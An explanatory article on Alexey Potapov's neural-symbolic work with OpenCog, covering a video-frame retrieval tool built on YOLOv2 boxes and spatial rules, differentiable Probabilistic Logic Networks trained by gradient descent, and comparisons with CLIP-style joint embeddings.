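# Alexey Potapov's neural-symbolic vision work with OpenCog: semantic image retrieval and Cognitive Module Networks

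## OpenCog and the problem of reasoning about images

OpenCog is an open-source cognitive architecture, a framework in which several reasoning and learning methods share one store of knowledge. Its developers want it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the full range of problems people can. OpenCog works on statements, so it can store the fact that a sparrow is a bird and draw conclusions from it, but it cannot interpret a photograph by itself. Deep neural networks can, and in 2018 and 2019 Alexey Potapov and colleagues at the SingularityNET Foundation in the Netherlands combined such networks with OpenCog to answer questions about pictures using OpenCog's logic.

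Potapov came to the problem from computer vision. An undated biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists him as head of a computer vision laboratory at the Vavilov State Optical Institute until 2014, a teacher of AI at ITMO University in St. Petersburg from 2007, and head of SingularityNET's AGI laboratory.

Potapov, Zhdanov and colleagues built a tool that finds video frames by the objects in them (*Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures*, 2018). Potapov, Belikov and colleagues rewrote OpenCog's probabilistic logic so that gradient descent could train it (*Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks*, 2019). In a companion paper, *Cognitive Module Networks for Grounded Reasoning* (2019), the same four researchers used a logical query to select which neural networks to run on an image.

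### Symbols and pixels

A colour photograph of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers, none of which means "cylinder" by itself. A logical rule about cylinders, however, doesn't use brightness values. Researchers call this mismatch the symbolic/subsymbolic gap. In *Perception Processing for General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2012) acknowledged that the exact boundary is subtle, but used "subsymbolic" for things like recognising patterns in masses of sensory data, and "symbolic" for grammar and logical reasoning, where a system manipulates tokens according to rules. Developers of image search engines call a version of this problem the "semantic gap", the distance between low-level image features and the concepts that users search for.

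The *Cognitive Module Networks* paper argues that purely neural models tend to learn statistical quirks of their training data instead of learning to reason. It also argues that purely symbolic systems, which need a vision program to turn the image into symbols first, are brittle and perform poorly.

Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2018) had already set out a broader position in *Vision System for AGI*. They complained that computer vision had broken up into isolated tasks such as object detection, stereo vision and shadow detection, while few researchers asked how to build a general vision system. They believed that this problem "cannot be reduced to a set of narrow tasks". They also criticized their own field because many cognitive architectures treated vision as a peripheral and relied on external modules only loosely connected to the rest.

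Their alternative starts from a definition of perception as inference. Let x be the current image and z a description of the state of the world behind it. The task is to compute

P(z | x) = o(x | z) · P(z) / P(x)

where o(x | z) is the probability that a world in state z would produce that image, and P(z) is the probability of that state given what came before. A model that maps images straight to labels (a *discriminative* model) is fast but narrow, because training bakes one fixed set of expectations into it. A *generative* model can produce an image from a description, so it can carry changing expectations and cope with unfamiliar views, at a heavy computational price. The authors concluded that a general vision system needs both.

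They backed this with small experiments on handwritten digits. In one, they trained two versions of a capsule network on eight digits. Capsule networks were meant to handle changes of viewpoint better than ordinary convolutional networks. Six of the digits appeared at every angle, while 3 and 4 appeared only within 45 degrees of upright. On 3s and 4s in that range, the two versions scored 99.04% and 98.27%. On the same digits turned roughly upside down, they scored 1.05% and 12.92%. Guessing among eight digits gives 12.5%, so the second version did about as well as guessing, and the first was systematically wrong. Neither version applied what it had learned about rotation from the other six digits to 3 and 4.

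Two digits are weak evidence for a thesis about vision as a whole, although this is the kind of failure that the authors' argument predicts. The OpenCog work carries over only part of the programme, the criticism of loosely attached perception. Its systems use discriminative networks and do not generate images.

### How OpenCog stores and derives facts

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a graph of nodes and links, both called atoms. A link in the AtomSpace can join more than two atoms, unlike a link in an ordinary graph, and can connect other links, which allows statements about statements. The contents are written in a language called Atomese. Queries and rules are atoms too, so Atomese is a programming language as well as a notation for facts.

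The differentiable-logic paper introduces the machinery with a small example. Suppose the AtomSpace holds two facts, here in simplified notation:

```
Inheritance(sparrow, bird)
Inheritance(bird, animal)
```

An inheritance link means "is a". Nothing in the store yet connects sparrows to animals. To get there, OpenCog uses a BindLink, a stored rule with a template to look for and a piece of graph to produce:

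```
FIND   Inheritance($X, $Y)  and  Inheritance($Y, $Z)
ADD    Inheritance($X, $Z)
```

The names with dollar signs are variables. A component called the Pattern Matcher searches the AtomSpace for every set of values that makes the whole template fit. The "and" requires both clauses to hold with the same values, and is not itself searched for in the graph. The two facts above give one solution: $X is sparrow, $Y is bird, and $Z is animal. The BindLink then produces Inheritance(sparrow, animal).

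Most knowledge is less certain than this, so atoms can carry a truth value, a pair of numbers. The *strength* is how probable the statement is, and the *confidence* is how sure the system is of that probability. A new link needs a truth value as well, and the BindLink gets one by calling an outside function, in a language such as Python or Scheme, that works it out from the truth values of the premises. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is OpenCog's set of rules for this kind of uncertain reasoning, each with its own formula. For the strength of a deduction like the one above, the formula has this form:

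P(animal | sparrow) = P(animal | bird) · P(bird | sparrow) + P(animal | not bird) · P(not bird | sparrow)

It assumes that once we know whether a thing is a bird, knowing that it is a sparrow doesn't change the probability that it is an animal. Suppose 95% of things labeled "sparrow" are birds, 98% of things labeled "bird" are animals (a few are decoys), and 20% of everything else is an animal. The conclusion that sparrows are animals then has a strength of 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.94.

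A conclusion usually takes more than one rule application. For example, given the added fact that an animal is a living thing, concluding that a sparrow is a living thing takes two applications. The Unified Rule Engine (URE) chains these applications together. In forward chaining, it picks facts and rules at random and adds the conclusions. In backward chaining, it starts from the statement to be proved and searches for a rule that could produce it, then for rules that could produce any missing premises, until every premise is already in the AtomSpace. Either way, the URE computes the final truth value through nested calls to outside functions, one for each step. It cannot inspect or change how those functions work internally, which matters for training the reasoning.

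OpenCog can't reason about a photograph of a sparrow until some program adds an atom that classes a region of the image as a sparrow. The simplest way to do this is to run a detector over the picture beforehand and store its labels, as the 2018 retrieval tool does. OpenCog also has the grounded predicate, whose truth it computes by running outside code at query time instead of looking it up. Cognitive Module Networks depend on the fact that this code can be a neural network.

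### Questions about pictures

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about an image. It suits research on the symbolic/subsymbolic gap because answering questions such as "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" requires both perception and a series of steps in the right order.

Visual question answering (VQA) is also easy to fake. In *CLEVR* (2016), Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues compared VQA systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. A system may answer "snow" to "What covers the ground?" because people tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it. The researchers tried to remove such cues with the CLEVR data set, which contains 100,000 computer-rendered scenes and about a million automatically generated questions. Each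 scene has three to ten objects: cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Every question comes with a functional program that yields the answer when run on the true description of the scene. For "How many red things are there?", the program filters for red objects and then counts them.

The generator also discards questions that make no sense for a given scene, such as one about "the cylinder" when the scene doesn't contain exactly one. It balances the answers within each family of questions so that guessing without the image is less likely to succeed. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* that a model given the questions without the images scored 47.0%, compared with 92.6% for people.

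CLEVR's creators warned that high accuracy on it is not a goal in itself, since a hand-built system with knowledge of its small world might do well there and be useless elsewhere. The warning is relevant to Potapov's work, which takes its main worked example from a CLEVR model.

That model is a neural module network. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) observed that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". They trained a collection of small networks, each for one task, and assembled a new network from them for every question. For "what color is the cat?", a module that locates cats passes its result to a module that classifies colours. A grammatical parser determines how the modules are connected, and the modules learn jointly from questions and answers.

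Andreas and colleagues called their approach "crucially not logical", because the modules pass each other fields of continuous numbers and only the final answer is discrete. Yet they also noticed that the layout need not come from a sentence. A user could write a database-style query for pictures with a cat and no dog, and the trained modules would carry it out. Potapov's group later worked in that direction, using OpenCog to write and run the query.

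The parser failed on CLEVR's long questions. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues replaced it with a *program generator*, a network that translates the question into a program, and an *execution engine*, which connects the corresponding modules. With correct programs for all 700,000 training questions, their system reached 96.9% accuracy; with 9,000 programs it reached 88.6%. But their modules are harder to interpret because they exchange large blocks of features, and a person who inspects those blocks learns little about what each module has done.

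### One question through the TbD model

Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, kept the program generator and redesigned the modules. In their model, TbD, the modules that pick out objects pass on only an *attention map*, a grid over the image with a number between 0 and 1 in each cell. A high number marks a place that matters for the question. Anyone can display the map as a picture and check whether it highlights the right object.

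Take "What color is the cylinder?". Before any module runs, a pretrained image network and a small additional network turn the picture into a grid of features, F. The program generator translates the question into two operations, and the model then computes

```
map    = filter_shape[cylinder](F, all ones)
colour = query_color(F, map)
answer = classifier(colour)
```

The cylinder filter takes the features and an earlier attention map as input. Here there is no earlier map, so it starts with a grid of ones, which includes the whole image. It outputs a map with high values on the cylinder and low values elsewhere. The colour module multiplies the features by this map, cell by cell, to suppress everything except the cylinder, and further layers encode the cylinder's colour. A final classifier converts this encoding into a probability for each possible answer, and the model returns the most probable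 one.

Longer questions use more kinds of module. For "to the right of", a *relate* module moves the attention to another part of the scene. The modules for "and" and "or" need no training because Mascharka and colleagues defined them as the cell-by-cell minimum and maximum of two attention maps. The first version of TbD scored 98.7% on CLEVR. Its designers noticed some stray background activity in the attention maps, and after they used the maps to refine the model, it scored 99.1%, the best result at the time.

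The program generator chooses the sequence of these steps from the question alone, before any module has processed the picture, and a fixed program executor runs the sequence from start to finish. The executor cannot change the sequence in response to what an early module finds, and it has no background knowledge to consult. The model has a module for colour questions and a classifier that can output "red", but it does not store the fact that red is a colour. Similarly, a network of this type with a module for birds but none for animals could not answer "Is there an animal?", although the BindLink from the sparrow example supplies the missing step. The *Cognitive Module Networks* paper proposes replacing the executor with OpenCog's general reasoner.

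A reasoner that reorders modules needs them to work correctly in an unfamiliar order, and training does not guarantee this. In *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, Berlot-Attwell (2021) reviewed a test by Bahdanau and colleagues that gave CLEVR-trained models new arrangements of familiar operations. A network with generic modules, much like those of Johnson and colleagues, failed to generalise even when given the correct program. A variant that passes small vectors between modules did far better. The comparison did not include TbD, so it remains an open question how well TbD's modules would have handled rearrangement.

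### Earlier attempts to connect OpenCog to vision

OpenCog had a general reasoner but no vision system. According to Goertzel, in 2012 it could not handle high-dimensional perceptual input; the characters it controlled in a virtual world received the coordinates of objects directly from the game engine. A 2009 design had paired OpenCog with a hierarchical attractor network, a neural network whose activity settles into stable patterns.

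The 2012 design used DeSTIN, a deep learning system with layers of nodes. Higher nodes cover larger regions of space and time, and each node predicts events in its own region. Goertzel planned for a pattern-mining program to search DeSTIN's internal states for recurring combinations and store them in the AtomSpace, where PLN would reason about them. PLN might infer that the visual patterns for a human nose and a rabbit's nose are related because people call both noses, even if DeSTIN represents them quite differently. The resulting concepts would go back to DeSTIN's nodes as additional patterns to scan for. Most of this had not been built when Goertzel described it.

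Potapov and colleagues objected to these designs for two reasons. Each relied on one particular kind of network, so OpenCog could not simply adopt whatever currently worked best in computer vision. Neither allowed end-to-end training, in which the error in a final answer is used to correct every component that contributed to it. Neural networks learn through backpropagation, which traces an error backward through a calculation and computes how much each adjustable number contributed. This requires an unbroken chain of operations from the network to the answer.

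In the older designs, that chain stopped where the reasoning began. If such a system received a picture of a blue cylinder and concluded, after several steps of inference, that the object was green, the error could not be passed back to correct the weights responsible for the mistake. The new patterns that DeSTIN received from OpenCog would not have fixed this, because they change what its nodes scan for without using the wrong answer in training. The 2018 retrieval tool has the same limitation, and Potapov and his colleagues described its integration as loose.

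## Finding video frames by objects and their positions

The 2018 tool takes a video and a request such as "a person left to a car", and returns the frames that match. Its neural network produces a list of labelled boxes before anyone makes a request. The reasoner receives only this list from the network and has no access to the pixels.

Potapov and colleagues presented the tool at the AGI 2018 conference in Prague. Two of the six authors worked at the technology company Cisco. The team wanted to avoid training a network for every complex concept. A network can learn "cyclist" from pictures with labelled people and bicycles, for example, but somebody has to label many such pictures, including negative examples, and then start again for the next concept. The team also thought a hard-coded search program with a fixed set of queries would be of little use. A general reasoner could combine the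 same few labels into many queries with no new training.

### Drawing the boxes

The group considered two pretrained object detectors. Deformable R-FCN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. YOLOv2 locates and classifies objects in one pass. As Redmon and Farhadi (2016) explain in *YOLO9000*, it reduces a 416-by-416 image to a grid of 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 845 in all. Each box has a position, a size, a score for whether it contains an object, and a probability for each class. A threshold then removes low-scoring boxes.

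Potapov and colleagues compared the detectors by making a video that showed their outputs side by side. Deformable R-FCN made fewer classification errors, but it found fewer objects and sometimes drew many boxes around the same one. They preferred YOLOv2 because it found more of the things a person might search for, such as parts of a room or items of clothing, though they warned that its many classification errors rule it out for some uses. Lowering the threshold brings in more objects and more mistakes. The group gives no counts, so the choice rests on what they noticed while watching the video.

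Redmon and Farhadi measured YOLOv2's average precision on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections. YOLOv2 scored 44.0 when a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. On a stricter version of the score, it reached 35.5 for large objects but only 5.0 for small ones, so it is poorly suited to finding ties or distant backpacks.

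A box counted as correct may still be too inaccurate for this tool, because its spatial rules depend on the box's edges. If a person spans pixels 50 to 120 across the image, a predicted box from 50 to 190 with the right height just passes the looser test, although its right edge is 70 pixels off.

Potapov and colleagues write that both detectors had learned the 80 object classes in COCO, yet their examples include "a painting with a person" and a box labelled "flowers". Neither "painting" nor "flowers" is among the 80 classes; the closest to flowers is "potted plant". Neither word is among the 272 candidate categories listed in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), from which the data set's creators chose. An expanded set of COCO labels, reproduced in *CoLLaVO* (2024), does contain "flower", but as uncountable "stuff" rather than as an object.

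The painting may be only an illustration, since it doesn't appear among the tested queries. But the box labeled as flowers is in one of the group's own frames, so either the detector could recognize more classes than they state or someone renamed a label. They may have used YOLO9000, a variant of YOLOv2 from the same paper. Redmon and Farhadi trained it on more than 9,000 classes by adding photographs that had labels but no boxes.

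### From boxes to an answer

Each box becomes a node in the AtomSpace, with links to its label, its frame and its coordinates. A BindLink that finds frames containing both a person and a car needs variables for two boxes and one frame, and requires both boxes to belong to that frame. A Python program generates the BindLink for whichever pair of objects the user wants.

Positions need a helper rule. In simplified notation, the rule for "right of" is:

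```
FIND   $Left1 is the left edge of $BB1
       $Right2 is the right edge of $BB2
       $BB1 and $BB2 are both in $Frame
       $Left1 > $Right2
ADD    RightTo($BB1, $BB2)
```

For example, a frame might have a person's box spanning 50 to 120 and a car's box spanning 200 to 400. With the car as $BB1 and the person as $BB2, the rule compares 200 with 120. Since 200 is greater, it records in a link that the car is to the right of the person. The query "a person left to a car" then matches a frame with a person, a car and this link between them.

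At first the AtomSpace holds no RightTo links, so matching the query directly would find nothing. Backward chaining calls the helper rule when a query needs such a link. Forward chaining could apply the rule to every pair of boxes in the store. Ten boxes in a frame make 90 ordered pairs, so one minute of video at 25 frames per second would require 135,000 comparisons for this relation alone, most of them for pairs no one had queried.

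The only difference between the paper's listing and the rule above is that the listing ties $Right2 to a node named "Left". This is apparently a misprint, given the variable's name. The printed rule would compare two left edges, so it would place a driver at 260 to 300 to the right of a car at 200 to 400, even though the driver is sitting in the car.

The intended rule, by contrast, can reject correct frames. If the person stretches out an arm and their box now ends at 220, the rule fails because the car's box starts at 200, although a viewer would still say that the car is on the right. Comparing the centres of the boxes, 135 and 300, would give the expected answer. However, a strict rule accepts fewer doubtful cases. *ESPLoRA* (2025), which describes a way to train image generators to place objects correctly, uses the same edge-to-edge test to label training pictures because rules based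 on centres were too ambiguous. That makes sense for training data, where doubtful pictures can be left out, but a search tool that leaves them out may lose the frame the user wanted.

OpenCog's truth values could let the rule hold to a degree. For instance, the strength of the RightTo link might be the share of the car's width that lies beyond the person's right edge, here 180 of 200 pixels, or 0.9. The reasoner could then combine this strength with the detector's confidence in the two labels. Potapov and colleagues suggested soft spatial relations of this kind but did not use truth values in the tool, so each relation was either true or false.

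Similar rules can cover boxes that intersect, lie inside other boxes or lie on top of them. None of these relations accounts for depth. A pedestrian who walks in front of a car can have a box entirely inside the car's box, and a rule based on containment alone would classify the pedestrian as inside the car.

### The published tests

The evidence consists of example frames from several videos. The paper shows correctly retrieved frames for four queries: a person inside a car, a person to the left of a car, a person with a tie, and a person with a backpack. It also mentions a successful search for "a person with a bag". Every query involved two objects, and the group had not yet added queries with three or more.

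Potapov and colleagues do not report the size of their data set, the tool's precision (the share of retrieved frames that match), or its recall (the share of matching frames that it retrieves). The examples show that the whole pipeline runs and can return the right frame, but how often it does so is unknown.

The group reported several failures. A recognition error caused one frame to come up wrongly for "a person with a backpack". Two more frames had badly drawn bounding boxes, which the group exposed with deliberately unnatural queries. In another frame, the boxes were defensible, but the vase's box lay inside the flowers' box. A normal query would miss this frame because people think of flowers as being in a vase.

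The unnatural queries relate to one of the group's six planned extensions, mining the AtomSpace for usual arrangements and flagging detections that break them. In their survey *Neuro-Symbolic AI in Computer Vision*, Russo, Morra and Lamberti (2026) describe a later detector, Faster-LTN, that applies a related idea during training, using rules such as "a car has wheels" to steer the network towards plausible labels.

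The group also wanted to use OpenCog's pattern-mining program to create new concepts, including visual analogies, and to add probabilistic queries and a natural-language interface. The other two proposals concerned events, such as one object approaching another. OpenCog, a neural network or both might handle these. The boxes in successive frames already contain some of the information this would need, since the gap between two objects shrinks as they approach each other.

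### Image search with joint embeddings

Potapov and colleagues judged that a purely neural alternative, learning a mapping between images and language, was "still not too practical" for retrieval. They argued that networks that captioned images or answered questions about them did not directly solve the search problem, were difficult to train, and were less flexible than knowledge-based systems.

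This was a fair judgement in 2018. In their review *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*, Barz and Denzler (2020) reported that deep learning had greatly improved searches for other pictures of the same object, such as a particular building. But when they tried those methods on a search that required understanding the image, simpler and more generic methods did better. Semantic retrieval still had no standard task definition or suitable benchmark. They also pointed out that a list of objects and their layout omits much of what people see in a picture, such as an activity or a mood. Labelled boxes have the same limitation.

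OpenAI's CLIP changed the situation in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training uses pictures with their captions. It adjusts both networks so that a picture and its own caption get a high score, and a picture and someone else's caption get a low one. The score is an inner product:

score(image, text) = z₁t₁ + z₂t₂ + … + zₙtₙ

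where z is the image vector and t is the text vector. The result is a *joint embedding*, a single space in which pictures and sentences can be compared. A search engine computes the image vectors once and stores them. For each query it computes one text vector and ranks the images by score.

Such a system has no list of 80 classes, so a user can type "painting", "flowers" or "a woman daydreaming" without anyone writing a rule. For finding pictures by their content, the 2018 judgement was out of date within three years. Hugo Latapie, one of the two Cisco researchers who co-wrote the retrieval paper, later took this route with *Ethosight* (Latapie, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a system for recognising behaviour and events in video. Cisco's *A New Dawn in Video Analytics* lists a joint embedding from Meta and a large language model from OpenAI among Ethosight's components.

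### Left and right

Joint embeddings are much worse at finding images by the positions of objects, which the OpenCog tool was built to do. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten of these models, including several versions of CLIP and the newer, related SigLIP 2, on 118,287 COCO photographs. For each query, such as a dog to the left of a sofa, the wrong candidates contained the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The models ranked the correct image above a wrong one 51.0% to 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given 21 candidates, they ranked the correct image first 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, compared with 4.8% for guessing. They did no better on "above" and "below".

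*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports an even lower figure for one version of CLIP. After the researchers reversed a spatial relation in the caption, the image vector was closer to the original caption than to the reversed one only 34% of the time. However, that test compares two captions for one image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had tried and dropped such a design because a model's general bias toward one wording can dominate the result. Their own result, which was close to chance, is safer to rely on.

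Sometimes the image vector records the objects' positions but the search can't use that information. On clean photographs of two objects, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained a simple classifier to tell left from right using part of the image vector, and it was correct 77% to 99% of the time. But when they searched a million captions for wording that would draw out the same information, they found it for only one of the ten models. In artificial pictures that differed only in arrangement, the grid of local features still recorded which object was on which side, but most models lost that information when they computed the final vector from the grid.

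Twenty-four models trained from scratch on 373,528 images averaged 50.0% on telling left from right, and training on a larger share of captions that stated a positional relation did not raise the score. The method may still be able to learn the distinction, since *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that small models of the same type learn it from simple one-dimensional images and apply it to new pairs of objects.

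Building a query out of parts doesn't work well with these vectors either. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that averaging the text vectors of the separate objects in a scene into one query lowered recall in the top ten results from 0.230 with ordinary CLIP to 0.094. A BindLink avoids this problem because adding a clause about a third object doesn't change the first two.

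Mostajabdaveh and Zhou propose fixing this by putting the coordinates back. Their method gives each local feature a horizontal position from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, multiplies the feature by that number and stores the average as an extra vector. If the parts of a picture that resemble a car are mostly on the right, the car's score on this vector is high. For "a person left of a car", the method subtracts the person's score from the car's, and a higher result indicates a better match. With this addition, the correct image scored higher than a reversed one 80.8% to 96.2% of the time.

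This figure depends on someone supplying the query as two named objects and a relation, much as the OpenCog tool requires. A simple parser extracted these from ordinary sentences for only 37% of the left/right queries, and using it lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 62.8%. The language interface that Potapov and colleagues left for later would have had the same problem.

### Whether boxes still have an advantage

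Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tested a method close to the 2018 tool. They gave the names of two objects to OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object a user names, and compared the centres of the best boxes. This method was right on 99.0% of the clean left/right photographs. On a harder set of everyday scenes, it answered nearly every question and got 77.5% right. Their stored-vector method scored 99.0% and 76.3% on the same two sets. Explicit geometry therefore still clearly beats an ordinary joint embedding on left and right, although the geometry doesn't have to come from boxes. Both methods fail about a quarter of the time on cluttered scenes.

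Using boxes is not clearly more accurate than using a model that processes the image and the question together. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that one such model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 99.4% on What's Up, a test with photographs of simple arrangements, and 87.2% and 93.1% on two sets of spatial questions about more varied photographs. BLIP-2, an older model, scored 29.0%, 53.7% and 51.0% when it compared separate image and text vectors. A purely neural system can therefore handle spatial relations well, even though CLIP handles them poorly.

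The OpenCog tool's remaining advantage is that it needs less computing time. A model like Qwen3-VL has to process every candidate image again for each new question, so it is better suited to checking a short list than to searching a whole archive. OWLv2 has a similar problem because it needs the object names before it can process an image. At the 0.27 seconds per image that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured on a graphics processor, an hour of video at 25 frames per second would take almost seven hours for each new pair of objects. At the 67 frames per second that Redmon and Farhadi reported, YOLOv2 would need about 22 minutes and would process the video only once. The OpenCog tool can then answer any number of questions from the stored coordinates, as long as they concern objects the detector already has labels for.

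## Training logical inference by gradient descent

When the retrieval tool returned a wrong frame, neither its detector nor its spatial rules could learn from the mistake. The 2019 differentiable-logic paper addresses the reasoning half of this problem and does not deal with images. Potapov and colleagues wanted OpenCog to correct the truth values in its knowledge store, and even the formulas of its logic, by comparing its conclusions with known answers.

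One of their examples is a set of questions, such as "What color is a canary?", with correct answers. OpenCog should be able to learn from these how strongly to link "yellow" and "red" to "color". At the time, a developer would most likely have had to write special code for that one task.

### Where the chain broke

The paper concentrates on one PLN rule, modus ponens: from "A implies B" and "A", conclude "B". When the premises are uncertain, the strength of the conclusion is

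P(B) = P(B|A) · P(A) + P(B|¬A) · P(¬A)

where ¬A means "not A". Suppose a fruit has a 0.9 probability of being an apple, 75% of apples are green, and 20% of other fruits are green. The probability that this fruit is green is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.695. A second step might use the facts that 80% of green fruits are unripe and 10% of the rest are. The same formula then gives 0.8 × 0.695 + 0.1 × 0.305, so the fruit is unripe with a probability of about 0.59.

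If the fruit turns out to be ripe, backpropagation traces the error to the 75% figure by multiplying sensitivities along the chain. The final answer changes by 0.7 (0.8 minus 0.1) per unit change in the probability of green, which in turn changes by 0.9 per unit change in P(green|apple). The product is 0.63, so lowering P(green|apple) from 0.75 to 0.74 lowers the final answer by 0.0063.

The deep learning library PyTorch computes such products automatically, but it needs a record of every operation between the adjustable number and the answer. This record, called a *computation graph*, consists of operations on tensors, PyTorch's arrays of numbers. OpenCog's truth values weren't tensors. A developer could have converted them to tensors at the start of each formula and converted the result back at the end, but the second formula would then have received 0.695 without the record of how it was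 computed. PyTorch could still have found the sensitivity of 0.7 in the second step, but it couldn't have traced the calculation back to the first step, so P(green|apple) would never have changed.

OpenCog can also store numbers as atoms, and developers could in principle have written the formulas in Atomese. But atoms are unique and permanent, so the atom for 0.3 can't become 0.5. Creating them also takes a lot of computation because OpenCog keeps them searchable. Atoms therefore suit fixed numbers, such as the 7 in "7 is prime", but not quantities that training adjusts repeatedly.

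Potapov and colleagues stored truth values as tensors and rewrote PLN's formulas as PyTorch operations. Each formula takes tensors from its premises and attaches a tensor to its conclusion, so the computation graph grows whenever the URE applies a rule. Because the URE chooses rules as it runs, the group needed a library that could build the graph during the calculation. PyTorch did this from the start, whereas TensorFlow originally required a fixed graph. The developer marks which truth values can change during training. PyTorch differentiates the formulas automatically, so nobody has to write a backward formula by hand for each rule.

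### The fruit experiment

The group tested the idea on imaginary apples and bananas that could be yellow, red or green. OpenCog held facts, such as that apple-001 is an apple, and general links, such as "apple implies green", whose strengths it had to learn. The researchers drew each fruit's colour at random using probabilities hidden from OpenCog. For each training query, PLN used modus ponens to infer how likely a particular fruit was to be a particular colour, and the program compared the result with the fruit's actual colour.

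Since apple-001 is certainly an apple, P(A) is 1 and the second half of the formula vanishes. The inferred probability is simply the strength of the link, P(green|apple). The program measures the error with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers:

Loss = −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if apple number i is green and 0 if it isn't, and pᵢ is the inferred probability. All the apples share one link, so every pᵢ is the same number p. With n₁ green apples and n₀ others, the loss and its slope are

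```
Loss  = −n₁ log p − n₀ log(1 − p)
slope = −n₁/p + n₀/(1 − p)
```

The slope is zero when n₁(1 − p) = n₀p, which gives p = n₁/(n₀ + n₁). If 30 of 40 apples are green, p is 0.75. Gradient descent raises p from 0.5, where the slope is −40, and lowers it from 0.9, where the slope is about +67. With small enough steps, p converges to 0.75 from either starting point.

The printed derivation contains two slips. The loss lacks its minus sign, and minimising it as printed would push p away from 0.75 towards 0 or 1. One intermediate line also has 1 − log P where it should have log(1 − P). The next line gives the derivative of the correct expression, so the result is still correct.

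Counting the green apples would have given the same answer, as noted in the paper. The method is useful when the green apples can't be counted directly. Suppose the training data records that 25 of the 40 apples are unripe but doesn't include their colour. Using the ripeness figures above, PLN calculates the probability that an apple is unripe as 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). Gradient descent would adjust p until this matched 25/40, which again happens at p = 0.75. The training procedure would be the same for a chain of ten rules, where solving for p by hand would be much harder.

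The experiment that Potapov and colleagues reported used one rule, and because P(A) was always 1, it never tested the P(B|¬A) term. They state that training found the right strengths, but they don't give the number of fruits, the final error or the running time. They also left out confidence, which would distinguish three green apples out of four from 300 out of 400. Both samples produce a strength of 0.75, but the second is much better evidence.

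### Training the formula as well

The same method can train a rule's formula. OpenCog already had tools to search for new rules, including an evolutionary program learner and a pattern miner, and the group hoped that gradient descent could learn the formulas for those rules.

The obvious method is to put adjustable weights into the modus ponens formula, but then nothing keeps the result between 0 and 1. If training arrived at 1.2 · P(B|A) · P(A) + 0.1, an apple that was certainly an apple, with a link of strength 0.9, would be green with a "probability" of 1.18. The group instead passed the weighted sum through a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose output always lies between 0 and 1:

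P(B) ≈ σ(w₀ · P(A) · P(B|A) + w₁ · P(A) + w₂ · P(B|A) + w₃)

This is nearly a single layer of a neural network, and the researchers suggest that deeper networks could approximate other rules. When they supplied the true values of P(B|A) and kept P(A) fixed, gradient descent found weights that, by their account, gave a good approximation, though they don't say how good. They add that the training set would need varied combinations of probabilities for the formula to handle all its inputs correctly.

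Some error is unavoidable. When P(A) is 1, one plausible set of weights reduces the formula to σ(5 · P(B|A) − 2.5). This turns 0.5 into 0.5 and 0.75 into 0.78, but it turns 1 into 0.92, when the conclusion should be certain. The approximation also has no input for P(B|¬A). Its weights can account for one typical value, but its output is the same whether 5% or 60% of other fruits are green.

Learning the formula and the truth values together creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose the weights are those just given and three-quarters of the apples are green. Training sets the link's strength to 0.72, because σ(5 × 0.72 − 2.5) is 0.75. Reversing the signs of the weights and replacing the link's strength with 1 − 0.72, or 0.28, gives σ(2.5 − 5 × 0.28), which is also 0.75. If every other link is reversed in the same way, the conclusions and the loss stay the same, so minimizing the loss does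 not determine which version the system learns.

In the reversed version, however, the AtomSpace contains a link that gives "apples are green" a strength of 0.28. The trained rule compensates for this, but no other part of OpenCog does. Any rule that applied an ordinary PLN formula to the link would be using a false premise, which undermines the purpose of a knowledge store that several methods share.

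The group addresses this by supplying some of the truth values. If the apple link is fixed at its true value of 0.75, the reversed formula gives 0.22 for apples and incurs a large loss. Training then has to find a formula that works on the ordinary scale, and the unknown banana links have to fit it. This works only to the extent that the known values cover the ways the formula could go wrong, and Potapov and colleagues wrote that a more principled solution might be desirable.

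### How Hyperon connects outside code and networks

OpenCog's developers have since rewritten most of the system from scratch as Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the decision partly to work by Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, who had connected the Torch deep learning library to OpenCog. The combination was "somewhat inefficient" because OpenCog ran much more slowly than neural network frameworks, especially on graphics processors. Goertzel called this a meaningful part of the motivation, along with OpenCog's wider problems of scale and ease of use. Bogdanov also co-wrote the differentiable-logic paper, but Goertzel was describing the Torch connection in general, not that paper in particular.

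Hyperon replaces Atomese with a new language, MeTTa (short for Meta Type Talk). The sparrow inference from earlier looks like this:

```
(Inheritance sparrow bird)
(Inheritance bird animal)
! (match &self (, (Inheritance $x $y) (Inheritance $y $z))
               (Inheritance $x $z))
```

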